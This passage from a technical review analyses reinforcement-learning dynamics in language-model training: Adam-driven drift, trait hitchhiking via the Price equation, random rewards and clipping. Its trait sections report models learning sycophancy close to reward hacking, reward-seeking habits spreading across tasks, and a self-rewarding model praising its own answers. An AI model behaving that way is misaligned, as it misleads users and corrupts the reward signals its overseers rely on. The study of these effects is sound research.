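Near saturation, some batches may also produce no gradient, but momentum keeps moving the parameter for a short while. With β₁ = 0.9, this movement totals about nine times the last step. That is about nine learning rates after a steady gradient but only about two after noise, because averaging has already made m smaller.

The second average adjusts much more slowly. With β₂ = 0.999, v takes about 690 steps to halve. If gradients suddenly became 100 times smaller, Adam's steps would also shrink at first, and √v would need about 9,200 steps to catch up. With β₂ = 0.95, it would need about 180. The noise therefore has to stay small for some time before its size stops affecting Adam's steps.

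A rare gradient that arrives after a long quiet period is divided by a small denominator, so it produces a large step. If v has decayed completely, the first step is α(1 − β₁)/√(1 − β₂), or 3.2 learning rates for β₂ = 0.999. Momentum extends the total to about 32 learning rates, about as far as 1,000 steps of noise would move the parameter. In steady noise, the same gradient would move it by about one learning rate. But v takes well over 7,000 steps to decay that far, and after 1,000 quiet steps the total is only about 1.6 learning rates. With β₂ = 0.95, a hundred quiet steps are nearly enough for the full effect, but the total is only about 6 learning rates. Near saturation, the gradient that ends a quiet period may come from a single scoring error.

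Making nonzero gradients rarer doesn't by itself shorten the random walk either. Suppose only one batch in 100 produces a nonzero gradient and β₂ is 0.999. The average v then falls to a hundredth of σ², so √v falls to a tenth of σ. Each nonzero gradient moves the parameter ten times as far, which exactly offsets having a hundredth as many of them. The walk shortens only when the gaps between nonzero gradients grow longer than the memory of v.

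Researchers ran into related problems before they trained language models this way. Dohare and colleagues (2023) linked Adam's default settings to control policies that collapsed late in long PPO runs. Ellis and colleagues (2024) proposed restarting Adam's step count when the training objective changes. Setting β₁ equal to β₂ also prevents oversized single steps, because m can then never exceed √v. *In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce* (2025) recommends equal values for training language models, though for performance rather than to limit step size.

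### Weight decay

AdamW also multiplies each parameter by 1 − αλ at every step, even when all the gradients are zero. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) uses this form with λ = 0.1, while Khatri and colleagues use 0.01. At their learning rate, 7,400 steps of decay shrink a parameter by 7,400 × 5 × 10⁻⁹, or 0.0037%. A parameter of 0.02 loses about 7 × 10⁻⁷, roughly a sixtieth of the distance noise would move it. With λ = 0.1, the loss would be 0.037%.

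The effect is this small because AdamW applies weight decay separately from the rescaled gradient. If the decay were part of the gradient, it would be the only part left after saturation, and Adam would enlarge it to a step the size of the learning rate. A KL penalty in the loss does contribute to the gradient, so Adam can enlarge it this way.

### Tokens that the policy never samples

Adam can also turn a small imbalance in the advantages into a steady drift. Decugis and colleagues study this with right-or-wrong rewards. In Dr. GRPO, the advantages in each group add up to zero. Their variant AsymGRPO divides the negative advantages by δ. Setting δ to 0.5 doubles the weight on failures and makes the *net advantage*, the sum over all outputs, negative, while values above 1 make it positive.

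δ changes the length of the expected gradient but not its direction, because making successes more likely and making failures less likely push the policy in the same direction on average. Decugis and colleagues therefore attribute δ's effect on entropy to the optimizer.

Their derivation concerns the model's output layer, which has a row of parameters w_j for each token j in the vocabulary. Multiplying this row by the hidden state h, the model's internal representation of the text so far, gives the token's logit. Making a sampled token more likely lowers the logit of every other token in proportion to its probability π_j. Added up over a batch, the push on the row of a token that the policy never sampled is

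−(Σ A_i) · π_j · h̄

where the sum runs over the advantages of all sampled tokens and h̄ is the average hidden state. The formula assumes that π_j does not vary systematically with the context.

Under SGD, this push is negligible because π_j is tiny. It also cancels on average, because on the rare occasions when the policy does sample the token, it gets a large push the other way. Adam divides by the recent size of the gradient, which removes π_j:

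Δw_j ≈ −α · sign(Σ A_i) · sign(h̄)

The logits of all unsampled tokens now move by the same amount, up when the net advantage is negative and down when it is positive. Rare large pushes no longer balance frequent small ones, because Adam enlarges the small ones and limits the large ones.

The drift can be fast. Qwen 2.5 7B, one of the models in the study, has hidden states with 3,584 entries. If these have an average size of 1 and the learning rate is 10⁻⁶, the logits move by 0.0036 per step. After 1,000 steps in the same direction, each unsampled token is about 36 times as likely, relative to a token whose logit has not changed.

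The proof covers only a simplified Adam in which β₁, β₂ and ε are all zero. In simulations with β₂ = 0.999, Decugis and colleagues saw the same effect for tokens sampled much less often than once in 1,000 steps. A realistic ε should weaken the effect for the rarest tokens, whose gradients are smallest.

They then varied δ while training Qwen 2.5 7B on programming problems. Entropy collapsed when δ was above 1 and rose when it was below 1, as the derivation predicts. The extra entropy did not bring more varied solutions. On LiveCodeBench v6, a set of programming problems, the model trained with δ = 0.5 solved 35.7% in a single attempt, against 37.4% for balanced Dr. GRPO. With 100 attempts per problem, the figures were 60.5% and 62.5%. On the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, the δ = 0.5 model scored higher, 43.1% against 37.9%, but each figure had a standard deviation of about five points.

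The trained parameters provide more direct evidence. In the 7B runs that gave failures extra weight, the output layer accounted for roughly 90% or more of the total change in the model, compared with less than 10% in balanced runs. In the sign-biased runs, over 99.9% of the vocabulary had the same sign along the main direction of change in the output layer, including Thai and Russian tokens that a programming task would hardly use. The prediction that all tokens move equally far has less support, because about 22% of the vocabulary accounted for half of the squared change along this direction, whereas equal movement would require 50%.

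The effect was weaker in a 32-billion-parameter model, where the output layer accounted for 4% of the change with extra weight on failures and 0.7% without it. That run also used a milder δ of 0.8, so model size may not be the only reason.

From the sign of the net advantage, Decugis and colleagues predict how published methods will behave:

| Net advantage | Method | Predicted entropy | Predicted result |
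|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | GRPO, Dr. GRPO | Slow decline | Stable |
| Zero | MaxRL (divides the advantage by the solve rate) | Slow decline | Stable |
| Negative | AsymGRPO with δ < 1 | Rises | Drift, early gains fade |
| Negative | AsymRL (baseline slightly above the group average) | Rises slightly | Mild drift |
| Negative on hard prompts | CoRPO (baseline with a minimum value) | Rises on hard prompts | Mild drift |
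| Positive | AsymGRPO with δ > 1 | Collapses | Signal runs out |
| Positive | REINFORCE (rewards of 0 or 1, no baseline) | Collapses | Signal runs out |
| Depends on solve rate | MC-GRPO (median as baseline) | Corrects itself | Stable |
| Depends on solve rate | Constant baseline | Rises on hard prompts, falls on easy ones | Amplifies collapse |

Their benchmark results include Dr. GRPO, REINFORCE and AsymGRPO, but not AsymRL, CoRPO or MC-GRPO, so the table contains only predictions for the last three.

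A constant baseline looks especially risky for a saturated policy. With a baseline of 0.5, a policy that is always right gets an advantage of +0.5 on every output. The expected gradient is zero, but the net advantage is always positive, and Adam keeps lowering the logits of unsampled tokens. Decugis and colleagues expect errors in a value model to have a similar effect. If the model predicts 0.99 when every output earns 1, the net advantage is only slightly positive, but Adam responds mainly to its sign. PPO's usual batch normalization subtracts the mean advantage, which should remove most of this bias.

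Dr. GRPO also has an imbalance. It sums the loss over tokens, so if wrong answers are longer than right ones, the net advantage is slightly negative. Standard GRPO removes this imbalance by dividing by answer length, but this division also creates the bias on shared openings described earlier.

The study's own method, FADE, starts out balanced and gives failures extra weight only when entropy falls below a target. It also shifts emphasis towards easier prompts as the average solve rate rises. The 7B model solved 40.7% of LiveCodeBench v6 in a single attempt with FADE and 37.4% with Dr. GRPO. For the 32B model, the figures were 63.1% and 62.0%.

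These runs were far from saturation, since the 7B model's average solve rate midway through training was only 0.3. At a solve rate of 0.98, FADE's formula would multiply the advantages in a group of eight with one failure by about 7.7. Before any extra weight on failures, the wrong answer's advantage would be −6.7, slightly larger in magnitude than with batch normalization.

### Training without Adam

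Mukherjee and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning on language models needs Adam at all. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO for about 270 steps, using a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ for AdamW and 0.1 for SGD. With answers limited to 3,000 tokens, the average scores on six mathematics and science benchmarks were:

| Model | AdamW | SGD |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 55.6 | 55.8 |
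| Qwen3-1.7B | 46.0 | 48.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 29.2 | 29.4 |

With a limit of 8,000 tokens, SGD was ahead on two of the three models. On programming benchmarks, it raised Qwen3-1.7B's average single-attempt score by more than eight points. However, the researchers tried five learning rates for SGD on Qwen3-8B but report only one for AdamW. Two of the six benchmarks are also AIME competitions with 30 problems each, so one problem is worth 3.3 points. Even so, these models probably did not need Adam to reach good accuracy.

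In Qwen3-8B, AdamW changed 8.7% of the parameters by more than 10⁻⁵, while SGD changed about 0.01%. Most of AdamW's changes were therefore unnecessary for reaching this accuracy, but they weren't necessarily noise, because AdamW may have found a different solution.

This count can also miss drift. The models use a 16-bit number format in which neighbouring values near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart. Over 270 steps at AdamW's learning rate, pure noise would typically move a parameter by 0.000016. The optimizer stores these changes in a more precise copy, but many disappear when it rounds the parameters to 16 bits.

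Mukherjee and colleagues also compared each new gradient with the accumulated momentum. At step 50, the cosine similarity was −0.007 in reinforcement learning and 0.997 in supervised training. They attribute the low value to the changing policy, which makes old gradients out of date, but noise would produce the same result. A steady signal with 5% of the strength of the noise would give a similarity of only about 0.01, yet the accumulated signal would overtake the accumulated noise after 400 steps. The measurement therefore suggests that noise can dominate individual gradients while a policy is still improving.

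None of this shows what happens late in training. The researchers recorded the optimizer's state at step 50, and the benchmarks measure accuracy at the end of fairly short runs. Their longest run lasted 500 steps and used tasks that become harder as the policy improves, so that the training signal would not run out. In that run, with answers of up to 8,000 tokens, AdamW scored 57.1 and SGD 56.5.

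The random walk and the enlarged steps after a quiet period are derived from Adam's formula. Decugis and colleagues measured the shared drift of unsampled tokens in language models, but well before saturation. A direct test would train one policy to saturation, continue training it from that point once with SGD and once with Adam, both at constant learning rates, and compare how far each optimizer moves it. If the derivation is right, the policy should nearly stop moving under SGD, while under Adam its distance from the starting point should grow with the square root of the number of steps.

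## How unrewarded traits change through chance and correlation

Noise can keep moving a model's parameters after the reward has stopped guiding them. Whether this is noticeable depends on how it changes the model's outputs. Most properties of an answer don't affect its reward. For example, a program that checks only the last line of a mathematics solution gives the same reward to a terse answer and a chatty one. A *trait* is any measurable property that doesn't affect the reward, though training can still make it more or less common.

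In *hitchhiking*, an unrewarded trait occurs more often in outputs that earn more reward, so it spreads with them. In *neutral drift*, the trait has no such tendency, but in a small sample it coincides with success or failure by chance. Both terms, and the equation that describes the two processes, come from population genetics.

### The Price equation for one training step

George Price published his equation in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes a trait's average from one generation to the next. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) derives the same equation for a step of reinforcement learning.

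Let s(y) be 1 if output y has the trait and 0 if it doesn't, and let T be the average of s over the policy's outputs. A training step multiplies the probability of each output by some factor:

ω(y) = π_new(y | x) / π_old(y | x)

Probabilities add up to 1 both before and after the step, so the average of ω over the old policy's outputs is 1. The new average of the trait is the old policy's average of ω · s. The change is therefore

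ΔT = E[ω · s] − E[s] = E[ω · s] − E[ω] · E[s] = Cov(ω, s).

The trait becomes more common if the step reinforces outputs that have it more than outputs that lack it. The reward doesn't appear in this equation. The factor ω includes everything that affected the update, such as the KL penalty and the optimizer's momentum.

A second term appears if the update can change the trait score of an output whose text stays the same:

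ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω · Δs]

The first term is *selection* and the second is *transmission*. Transmission is zero for traits of the output, because a polite answer is equally polite whichever version of the model wrote it. It can be nonzero for internal traits, such as how strongly a text activates a feature in the model, because the same text may activate that feature more or less strongly after the update.

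The equation is an identity, so it holds for any training step. But calculating ω requires the new policy, so the equation can only describe a change after it has happened. Predicting the change requires a rule that relates advantages to ω. In the simplest case, the step multiplies each output's probability by 1 + ηA, where A is the advantage and η is the step size. The trait then changes by η · Cov(A, s). A language model follows this rule only roughly because its outputs share parameters, so reinforcing one answer also changes the probability of similar ones.

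### One failure among eight answers

Take the earlier group of eight answers, with an advantage of +0.125 for each of the seven right ones and −0.875 for the wrong one. Suppose that four of the eight use bullet points, including the wrong answer, and that the scorer ignores formatting. The advantages average zero, so the covariance is the average of A · s:

(3 × 0.125 − 0.875) / 8 = −0.0625

This step makes bullet points rarer only because the single failure happened to contain them. If the failure had been one of the four answers without bullet points, the covariance would have been +0.0625. When bullet points have nothing to do with correctness, these two cases are equally likely, and the covariance averages zero over many such groups.

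The same number is the exact gradient in a model where a single logit controls how often the policy uses bullet points. If that frequency is q, the gradient of the log-probability is 1 − q for an answer with bullet points and −q for one without. The advantages sum to zero, so the terms containing q cancel and leave −0.0625. With group normalization, the result is −0.19.

A failed response has many incidental properties besides its formatting, such as its length, its opening phrase and perhaps a digression. The update pushes against all of them at once.

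Now suppose the trait has a real connection with correctness. If it occurs in a fraction a of right answers and a fraction b of wrong ones, its covariance with the reward is

Cov(r, s) = p(1 − p)(a − b),

where p is the solve rate. Hitchhiking therefore fades near saturation in the same way as the reward gradient. The table shows the push on the trait's logit from an average group of eight, without normalization, when bullet points appear in 50% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones.

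| | Solve rate 50% | Solve rate 98% |
|---|---|---|
| Average push from the real correlation | −0.022 | −0.0017 |
| Typical size of the random push | 0.083 | 0.023 |
| Groups before the correlation outweighs chance | about 14 | about 180 |

As reward approaches saturation, systematic change in a trait again shrinks faster than random change, so chance dominates for longer, even when the trait is correlated with success.

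The drift in this simple model is small. With plain SGD and a learning rate of 0.1 per group, the solve rate takes about 650 groups to rise from 50% to 98%. In that time, an unrelated trait that starts at 50% typically drifts by about 3 percentage points. Over the next 650 groups it drifts by about one more point, because few groups now contain a failure. Dividing by the group's standard deviation would make the random pushes about three times as large when the solve rate is near 98%. Adam would largely cancel the slowdown, as it does for individual parameters.

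Soubki and colleagues define hitchhiking more broadly, to include any trait that the reward doesn't explicitly target and whose covariance with ω, averaged over a run, is nonzero. In a single run, chance alone will almost always make that average nonzero, so their definition also covers neutral drift. Repeating the run with different random seeds distinguishes drift from a real correlation, because only a real correlation pushes the trait in the same direction each time.

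### How one correct method can displace another

Rad and colleagues describe training as competition between *modes*, which are recurring ways of answering a prompt. Their starting point is the replicator equation, a standard model of natural selection:

dp_i/dt = p_i (f_i − f̄)

Here p_i is the probability of mode i, f_i is its fitness, and f̄ is the average fitness of all modes. A mode grows if its fitness is above average.

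One might expect fitness simply to equal the advantage, in which case two equally correct methods would keep their relative shares. In Rad and colleagues' equations for GRPO, however, fitness is the advantage multiplied by the mode's own probability. The policy samples common modes more often, so their logits receive more reinforcement. Among correct modes, if y_i is the share of mode i, this gives

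dy_i/dt = κ y_i (y_i − Σ y_j²).

Suppose one method produces 60% of the correct answers and another 40%. The squares of these shares sum to 0.52, so the first method's share grows at a rate of κ × 0.6 × 0.08, or 0.048κ, and the second shrinks at the same rate. The gap widens until the method that started more common produces nearly all the correct answers.

This change comes from a bias in the training algorithm. The reward does not cause it, since both methods earn the same reward. Neutral drift does not cause it either, because it happens even with infinitely large groups and always favours the method that is already ahead. Rad and colleagues also analyse an update that penalizes the KL divergence from the current policy. This update multiplies each method's probability by a factor that depends only on its advantage, so the two methods would stay at 60% and 40%.

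The process continues only while some attempts fail. With a perfect scorer and group normalization, κ is proportional to √(p(1 − p)), where p is the solve rate, so κ is 3.6 times smaller at a solve rate of 98% than at 50%. A policy may therefore lose much of its variety before saturation and then continue to narrow slowly.

Training pushes hardest against the most common errors, so the remaining errors become more evenly spread. Near saturation, consecutive failures may therefore have little in common, and the incidental traits that training suppresses along with them would vary from one failure to the next.

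### Finite groups and genetic drift

Rad and colleagues account for the finite size of groups in GRPO by adding a noise term with the form of the Wright–Fisher model of genetic drift. In that model, a gene variant becomes more or less common by chance because only a finite number of individuals reproduce. In GRPO, the noise arises because the policy learns from a finite group of sampled outputs, so it would remain even if every output were scored perfectly. It is proportional to 1/√G, where G is the group size, so using 32 outputs instead of 8 halves it.

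The analogy is less exact for rare traits. In the Wright–Fisher model, a variant at 1% frequency drifts about a fifth as fast as one at 50%. Rad and colleagues apply the noise directly to the probabilities, but a model's gradient steps act on logits. In the one-logit example above, a trait at 1% drifts less than a hundredth as fast as one at 50%. Chance should therefore mostly change behaviours the policy already shows fairly often, and only rarely make a very rare behaviour common.

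When J, the scorer's true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate, is zero, only sampling noise changes the policy. When J is negative, wrong answers pass at a higher rate than right ones, and their share grows until they dominate. When J is positive, scoring errors do not change where training ends up, but they slow it down. At J = 0.5, training takes about twice as many steps as with a perfect scorer.

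Rad and colleagues tested the role of J by training Qwen-2.5-3B with GRPO on Python programming problems and corrupting the rewards to different degrees. Accuracy on held-out problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. This supports the predicted change of direction at J = 0, but it says little about neutral drift. The curves are averages over several runs, and in an average, runs that drift in different directions cancel out. The relevant quantity would be how far the runs at J = 0 spread apart, on traits other than accuracy as well. (In practice, clipping can give even random rewards a consistent effect.)

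### A model that learns to follow hints

Soubki and colleagues first simulated hitchhiking with a table of 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. A hidden quality score determined how likely an action was to earn the reward. Some actions also had a trait that correlated with quality but did not affect the reward. Over 2,000 GRPO updates, the trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative.

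They then trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on arithmetic questions with four answer options. Except in the control group, each prompt included a suggestion from a user, such as "My guess is B". The suggestion was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct. Each run had 100 updates, and for each update the model answered 16 new questions eight times each.

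Sycophancy was measured on 512 fixed questions, each asked with two different wrong suggestions. The score is how often the model picks a particular wrong option when the user suggests it, minus how often it picks that option when the user suggests the other wrong one. A model that ignores suggestions scores 0, and one that always copies them scores 1. The subtraction keeps ordinary arithmetic mistakes from being counted as sycophancy.

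When suggestions were right 75% or 90% of the time, two of the three runs ended up following almost every wrong suggestion. At 50%, one of the three did. At 25%, at 10% and in the control group, the rate of following wrong suggestions finished near zero. This threshold makes sense because a random guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so copying suggestions beats guessing only when they are right more often than that.

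Chance also affected the results, since runs with equally reliable suggestions had different outcomes. A model can earn rewards either by doing the arithmetic or by copying the suggestion, and random events early in training may affect which it learns first.

The term "hitchhiker" fits this sycophancy only loosely. In the simulation, the trait had no effect on the reward. Here, copying the suggestion can itself earn reward, and a model that always copied would score 90% in the run with the most reliable suggestions. Since the designers wanted the model to do arithmetic, copying is close to reward hacking. The covariance is the same in both cases, so it cannot be used to tell whether a trait causes the reward or merely accompanies it.

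The Price estimate of the final change, averaged over the three runs in each condition, was within 0.016 of the measured value. The Price equation is an identity, so this agreement mainly confirms that about 1,000 sampled answers are enough to estimate the covariance at each step.

### Hitchhiking inside the model

In a second experiment, Soubki and colleagues tracked internal features of Qwen3.5-2B-Base over 20 training updates on GSM8K. They found the features with a sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's internal activity into more interpretable components. Before training, they chose five features that correlated positively with correct answers, five that correlated negatively, and five controls with a correlation near zero. They trained only the layers above the one where they measured the features, so transmission was zero.

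The positive features generally rose and the negative ones fell. Most of this change happened in the first three to five updates, although the share of correct answers kept increasing afterwards. The controls stayed close to their starting levels overall.

Some of the controls' movement was not random. In another version of the experiment, with every layer trainable, selection had lowered two of the controls by 0.048 and 0.059 after three updates in one run, and by 0.041 and 0.055 in another, with 95% intervals well away from zero. Neutral drift would be unlikely to produce such similar changes twice. One possible cause is that the correlations, which were measured only before training, changed once it began. Another is a change in answer length, because each feature's score is its highest activation anywhere in the answer. In either case, a trait unrelated to reward at the start of a run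 may not stay neutral.

When all the layers were trained, the average size of transmission was 55% of the observed change for the positive features, compared with 2% for the negative ones. In one case, selection raised a feature by about 0.10 because outputs that activated it strongly became more common. Transmission lowered the same feature by about 0.14 because the updated model activated it less on the same text. The total was a small decline, so looking only at that would miss that training was favouring outputs that activated the feature strongly.

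Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty from the reward for any undesirable trait that training amplifies. This requires knowing which trait to measure. Near saturation, the penalty could also dominate the update, like the brevity bonus described earlier.

### Traits that help on many tasks

The training pressures on a trait also add up across different kinds of tasks. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common. The paper reports checks of the framework on different training pipelines and models. The aim is to identify which pressures make misaligned traits spread, so that developers can address the cause.

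It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments. For example, suppose a run has 1,000 updates, divided equally among ten kinds of task. A trick that helps with only one kind benefits from 100 updates, while a habit that helps with all ten benefits from 1,000. If the run had only one kind of task, both would benefit from all 1,000.

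Seeking reward is one such general habit. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion from a toy model, in which enough variety in training allows reward-seeking reasoning to dominate even when it is very rare at the start. The rarer it is at the start, the more variety is required.

Solved tasks contribute almost nothing to the covariance, so selection near saturation comes mainly from tasks that still produce failures. A trait that helps on a few difficult tasks can spread to all of the policy's outputs because the same parameters produce them.

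### Sixty models that scored themselves

In the experiments so far, the rule for assigning rewards stayed fixed while the policy changed. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) had a model score its own answers, so the scoring could change along with the policy. Zhong trained Qwen3.5-2B with GRPO for 600 steps on 2,400 prompts, mostly about AI risk, the model's own nature and moral dilemmas. After each answer, Zhong asked the model to choose a reward from 0 to 9, without giving any criteria. In 30 runs, Zhong asked only for a grade. In the other 30, Zhong also told the model that it was in training and could use the chance to shape itself.

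All 60 runs started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, but they produced 60 different models. Some claimed human-like feelings, while others expressed bliss, professed loyalty to the Party or wrote strings of hyphenated words. The original model always identified itself as Qwen3.5, made by Alibaba, whereas the trained models gave identities ranging from Llama-3 to the Guardian Angel of China. Many also claimed to be conscious, but this is hard to interpret because many had begun to answer yes to any question.

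Random sampling probably started these differences, since the runs shared a starting model and a sequence of prompts. But the rewards were not necessarily pure noise. Under neutral drift, a gain in one step doesn't make a trait more likely to gain in the next. Here, the ratings could depend on what an answer contained, and each update changed the model that gave the next ratings. Suppose ecstatic answers become slightly more common in one run by chance, and the model rates them highly. Training makes them more common still, and may also make later ratings of them more favourable. The same process can favour a different style in another run. Small chance differences can grow into large ones because there is no answer key or fixed reward model to pull the runs back to a common standard.

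One trained model's answers included the claim that they were a complete draft deserving "a full Band 10/10". Training rewarded the model's self-rating only for being a valid number and did not directly encourage higher ratings. The praise therefore may not have come from selection for reward, even though praising an answer inside the answer is an obvious way to obtain a high self-rating.

The ratings were also often high from the start, which resembles saturation. When Zhong asked the untrained model to grade 248 of its own answers, it gave a single number for 71 of them, and 42 of those numbers were 9.

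Zhong describes the work as mostly a toy project and did not test the effect of most design choices. Drift and feedback would both make runs differ, so the divergence of the 60 runs is not enough by itself to tell them apart. One useful test would be to replace the ratings with random numbers drawn in the same proportions. If those runs diverged just as far, drift could explain the result without feedback.

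### How much drift researchers have measured

The theory of neutral drift is much more developed than the measurements of it. Rad and colleagues derive its mathematical form, but their programming experiment tested whether accuracy rises or falls under a noisy scorer. Zhong's runs diverged a long way, but the reward changed with the policy, so the divergence may not have been neutral drift.

The internal features that Soubki and colleagues tracked changed while the policy was still learning. In the version that trained only the upper layers, the share of correct answers rose from 16% to only 63%. Their arithmetic runs without suggestions came closer to saturation. By the end, these models answered 99% of questions correctly when no suggestion was present, and their sycophancy was still near zero. This is weak evidence that one unrewarded trait stayed stable, because the runs lasted only 100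 updates and the models spent some of those learning the arithmetic.

Large training runs are not designed to answer the question either. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes four weeks of reinforcement learning with more than 100 million outputs, during which capabilities kept improving with no sign of a plateau. Developers training at this scale want tasks the policy has not yet solved.

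Researchers could measure drift by making many copies of a saturated policy and continuing to train each one with a different random seed. They would need to choose the traits in advance and measure them at regular intervals. Under neutral drift, a trait's average across the copies should stay where it started while the copies spread apart. If the average moves, the cause is a hidden correlation with reward or a bias in the training method.

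The test would need large samples. With 512 outputs per measurement, the estimate for a trait at 50% has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points, which is too large to reliably detect the one-point drift in the simple model above. Using 10,000 outputs would reduce the error to half a point.

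## Random rewards, clipping and the pull of the KL penalty

Replacing the reward with a coin toss shows how a training method changes a policy on its own. This is the neutral case J = 0, in which the policy should only drift randomly. If repeated runs change in the same way, the reward can't be the cause. A saturated policy with an imperfect scorer is in a similar position.

### Coin tosses that raised test scores

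The best-known experiment with random rewards is in *Spurious Rewards* (Rulin Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025). The paper trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a math-specialized model, with GRPO and gave each answer a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability. Accuracy on MATH-500, a test of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 points from 49.4%. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points, and rewarding answers that matched a wrong label raised it by 24.1.

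Other models responded differently. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B began to improve only after about 100 steps and gained just 4.9 points on AMC, another competition test. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models made clear gains with every reward except the random one. OLMo 2 models stayed roughly flat under uninformative rewards, and Llama models improved little or got worse.

Accuracy eventually rose by 15 to 20 points whether the probability of a reward was 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 or even 0.001, though at different speeds. At 0 the policy didn't change. Of the runs that improved, the one at 0.001 was the closest to saturation, because almost every answer received the same reward. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), which reuses these settings, lists 16 answers per prompt and a batch size of 128. If the batch size counts prompts, only about two groups per batch contained any difference in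 reward. Normalization and Adam both keep such rare gradients from shrinking, which may be why so few groups were enough.

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so if most of the randomly rewarded answers are correct, most of the penalized ones are too. The policy's improvement therefore can't be explained by most of the rewarded answers being correct. Shao and colleagues looked for an explanation in habits the model already had. Before training, 65% of its answers to MATH-500 contained Python code, although it had no way to run the code. These answers were right 60.9% of the time, much more often than the rest. Under random rewards, the share with code rose as high as 95.6%.

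Much of this improvement didn't need training. When the researchers made the untrained model begin with "Let's solve this using Python", its accuracy rose from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same opening lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy from 36.8% to 15.2%, so a method that strengthens existing behaviors wouldn't help every model.

### Memorized problems and weak baselines

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) offer another explanation, that Qwen had already seen the test problems. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. The model reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems correctly. For Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench problems released in May 2025, Qwen reproduced none of the missing text and answered only 2% correctly.

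They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on newly generated arithmetic expressions, which it could not have memorized. Correct rewards gave steady gains, while random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable improvement. *Spurious Rewards* reports a similar result on AIME 2025, whose questions postdate the models' training data. Rewards other than the correct one changed accuracy by only −0.4 to +4.5 points.

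Wu and colleagues also found that the starting score was misleadingly low, because Qwen's base models did much worse when the prompt used the official chat template. Training largely brought the models up to the score they had got without the template before training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu similarly argue that a claimed gain in reasoning should at least beat what a few worked examples in the prompt achieve without any training.

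In *Heuristics Considered Harmful*, Oertell and colleagues (2025) dispute the result, attributing the reported gains to quirks of the algorithm and the evaluation. According to Chen and colleagues, random rewards did not consistently improve reasoning in Oertell's experiments and sometimes damaged it. But Oertell and colleagues limited answers to 1,024 tokens, halved the batch size, trained on different problems and used a learning rate of 10⁻⁷ instead of 5 × 10⁻⁷. If random rewards produce a random walk, a policy taking steps a fifth as large needs 25 times as many to cover the same distance. The lower learning rate alone may therefore have kept their runs closer to the starting policy.

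### Why clipping favours likely tokens

Random rewards don't push the policy in any particular direction on average, but clipping can bias the updates. PPO and GRPO set clipping limits in proportion to a token's probability at the start of the batch. With ε = 0.2, a token at 2% can gain at most 0.4 percentage points before its gradient stops, while one at 80% can gain 16. A token above about 83% never reaches the upper limit, because that would require a probability above 100%.

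Gradient steps also change the probabilities of unlikely tokens by larger proportions, so both limits mainly affect unlikely tokens. Suppose that a token starts at 2%, and that without clipping one batch would multiply its probability by 1.4 after a reward and divide it by 1.4 after a penalty. If clipping holds the token exactly at the limit, the results are:

| Clipping | After a reward | After a penalty | Average |
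|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.80% | 1.43% | 2.11% |
| Upper limit only | 2.40% | 1.43% | 1.91% |
| Lower limit only | 2.80% | 1.60% | 2.20% |
| Both limits | 2.40% | 1.60% | 2.00% |

The upper clipping limit restricts how much probability unlikely tokens can gain when they are rewarded by chance, which concentrates the policy on what it already does and lowers its entropy. The lower limit raises entropy by restricting how much probability those tokens can lose. The upper limit has the larger effect here because it allows a token's probability to rise by a factor of only 1.2, while the lower limit of 0.8 allows it to fall by a factor of 1.25.

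*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) proves both effects for a simplified policy in which one token has most of the probability. Language models usually meet this condition. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a single token had at least 90% of the probability at 78% of positions before training and at 92% after 360 steps.

Their experiments agree with the proof. When they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K with random rewards, tightening the upper clipping limit lowered entropy, while tightening the lower limit raised it. With both set at 0.2, the upper limit had the larger effect and entropy fell. Entropy also fell in Llama and OLMo models. In a model with randomly initialized weights, whose probabilities were nearly uniform, entropy stayed almost constant, as the theory predicts.

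Park and colleagues also checked that Adam doesn't reverse the effect. They copied a model and its optimizer state after one update with ordinary, informative rewards, then gave the copies the same second update with different clipping. Clipping only at the lower limit raised entropy by 0.0005, and clipping only at the upper limit lowered it by 0.0016. These changes come from a single update, but changes like them can build up over thousands of updates.

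### Runs with and without clipping

Shao and colleagues proposed that this bias explains the gains from random rewards because it strengthens habits such as writing code. To test this, they turned clipping off in one version and, in two others, took only one gradient step per batch, so the policy was always the same one that had generated the answers. Over 650 steps, none of these runs matched the rise in code use or accuracy seen with clipping. But when they repeated the unclipped runs with other random seeds, accuracy rose in some and fell in others. In the 2026 revision of their abstract, they present clipping as the explanation and write that random rewards can produce large gains without any genuine improvement in capability.

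Chen and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They used the same model and hyperparameters, with no KL penalty, but prompted the model to put its final answer in a box. Accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it. At tighter clipping limits of 0.15 and 0.1, some runs failed to improve, but the successful ones reached about 70% accuracy, as did successful runs with looser limits.

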